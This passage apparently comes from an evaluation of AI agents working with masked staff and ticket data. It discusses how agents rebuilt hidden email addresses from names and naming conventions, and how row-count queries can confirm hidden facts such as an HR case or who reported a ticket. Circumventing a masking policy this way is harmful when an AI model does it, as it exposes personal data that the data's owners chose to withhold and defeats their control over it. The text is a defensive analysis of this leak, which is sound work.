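The reconstructed addresses would also pass a label check, because the agents built them from public parts. One argument against counting them as leaks is that an address that follows from a name and a known convention was never secret, so masking it only makes the agent's work harder. The usual reply is that confirming a guessed address still discloses it.

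The two-run test distinguishes a guess from its confirmation. A guess based on visible data stays the same whatever address is stored, while a row count that confirms the guess depends on the stored address.

How much a confirmation reveals depends on how uncertain the fact was. If the convention holds for 95% of staff, confirming a guessed address raises its probability only from 95% to 100%, which is hardly worth preventing. Half the people in the staff table have an HR case, so confirming that Mira has one raises the probability from 50% to 100%. In a ticket system, the secret is often the connection between a person and a record. Anyone may be able to guess Yara Singh's address, but a filter on the reporter's address that returns a particular ticket reveals that she reported it.

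The objection is mostly right about the four reconstructed addresses but wrong about the row counts. The addresses aren't entirely harmless, because a reader can't tell whether the agent looked them up or guessed them, and will probably assume it looked them up. The guesses were also correct, so the reader received working addresses that the policy was meant to withhold. An instruction not to guess hidden values is easy to add and may help. But if the concern is that outsiders will write to staff, masking addresses that anyone can derive won't prevent it, and restricting who can send mail to them would do more.
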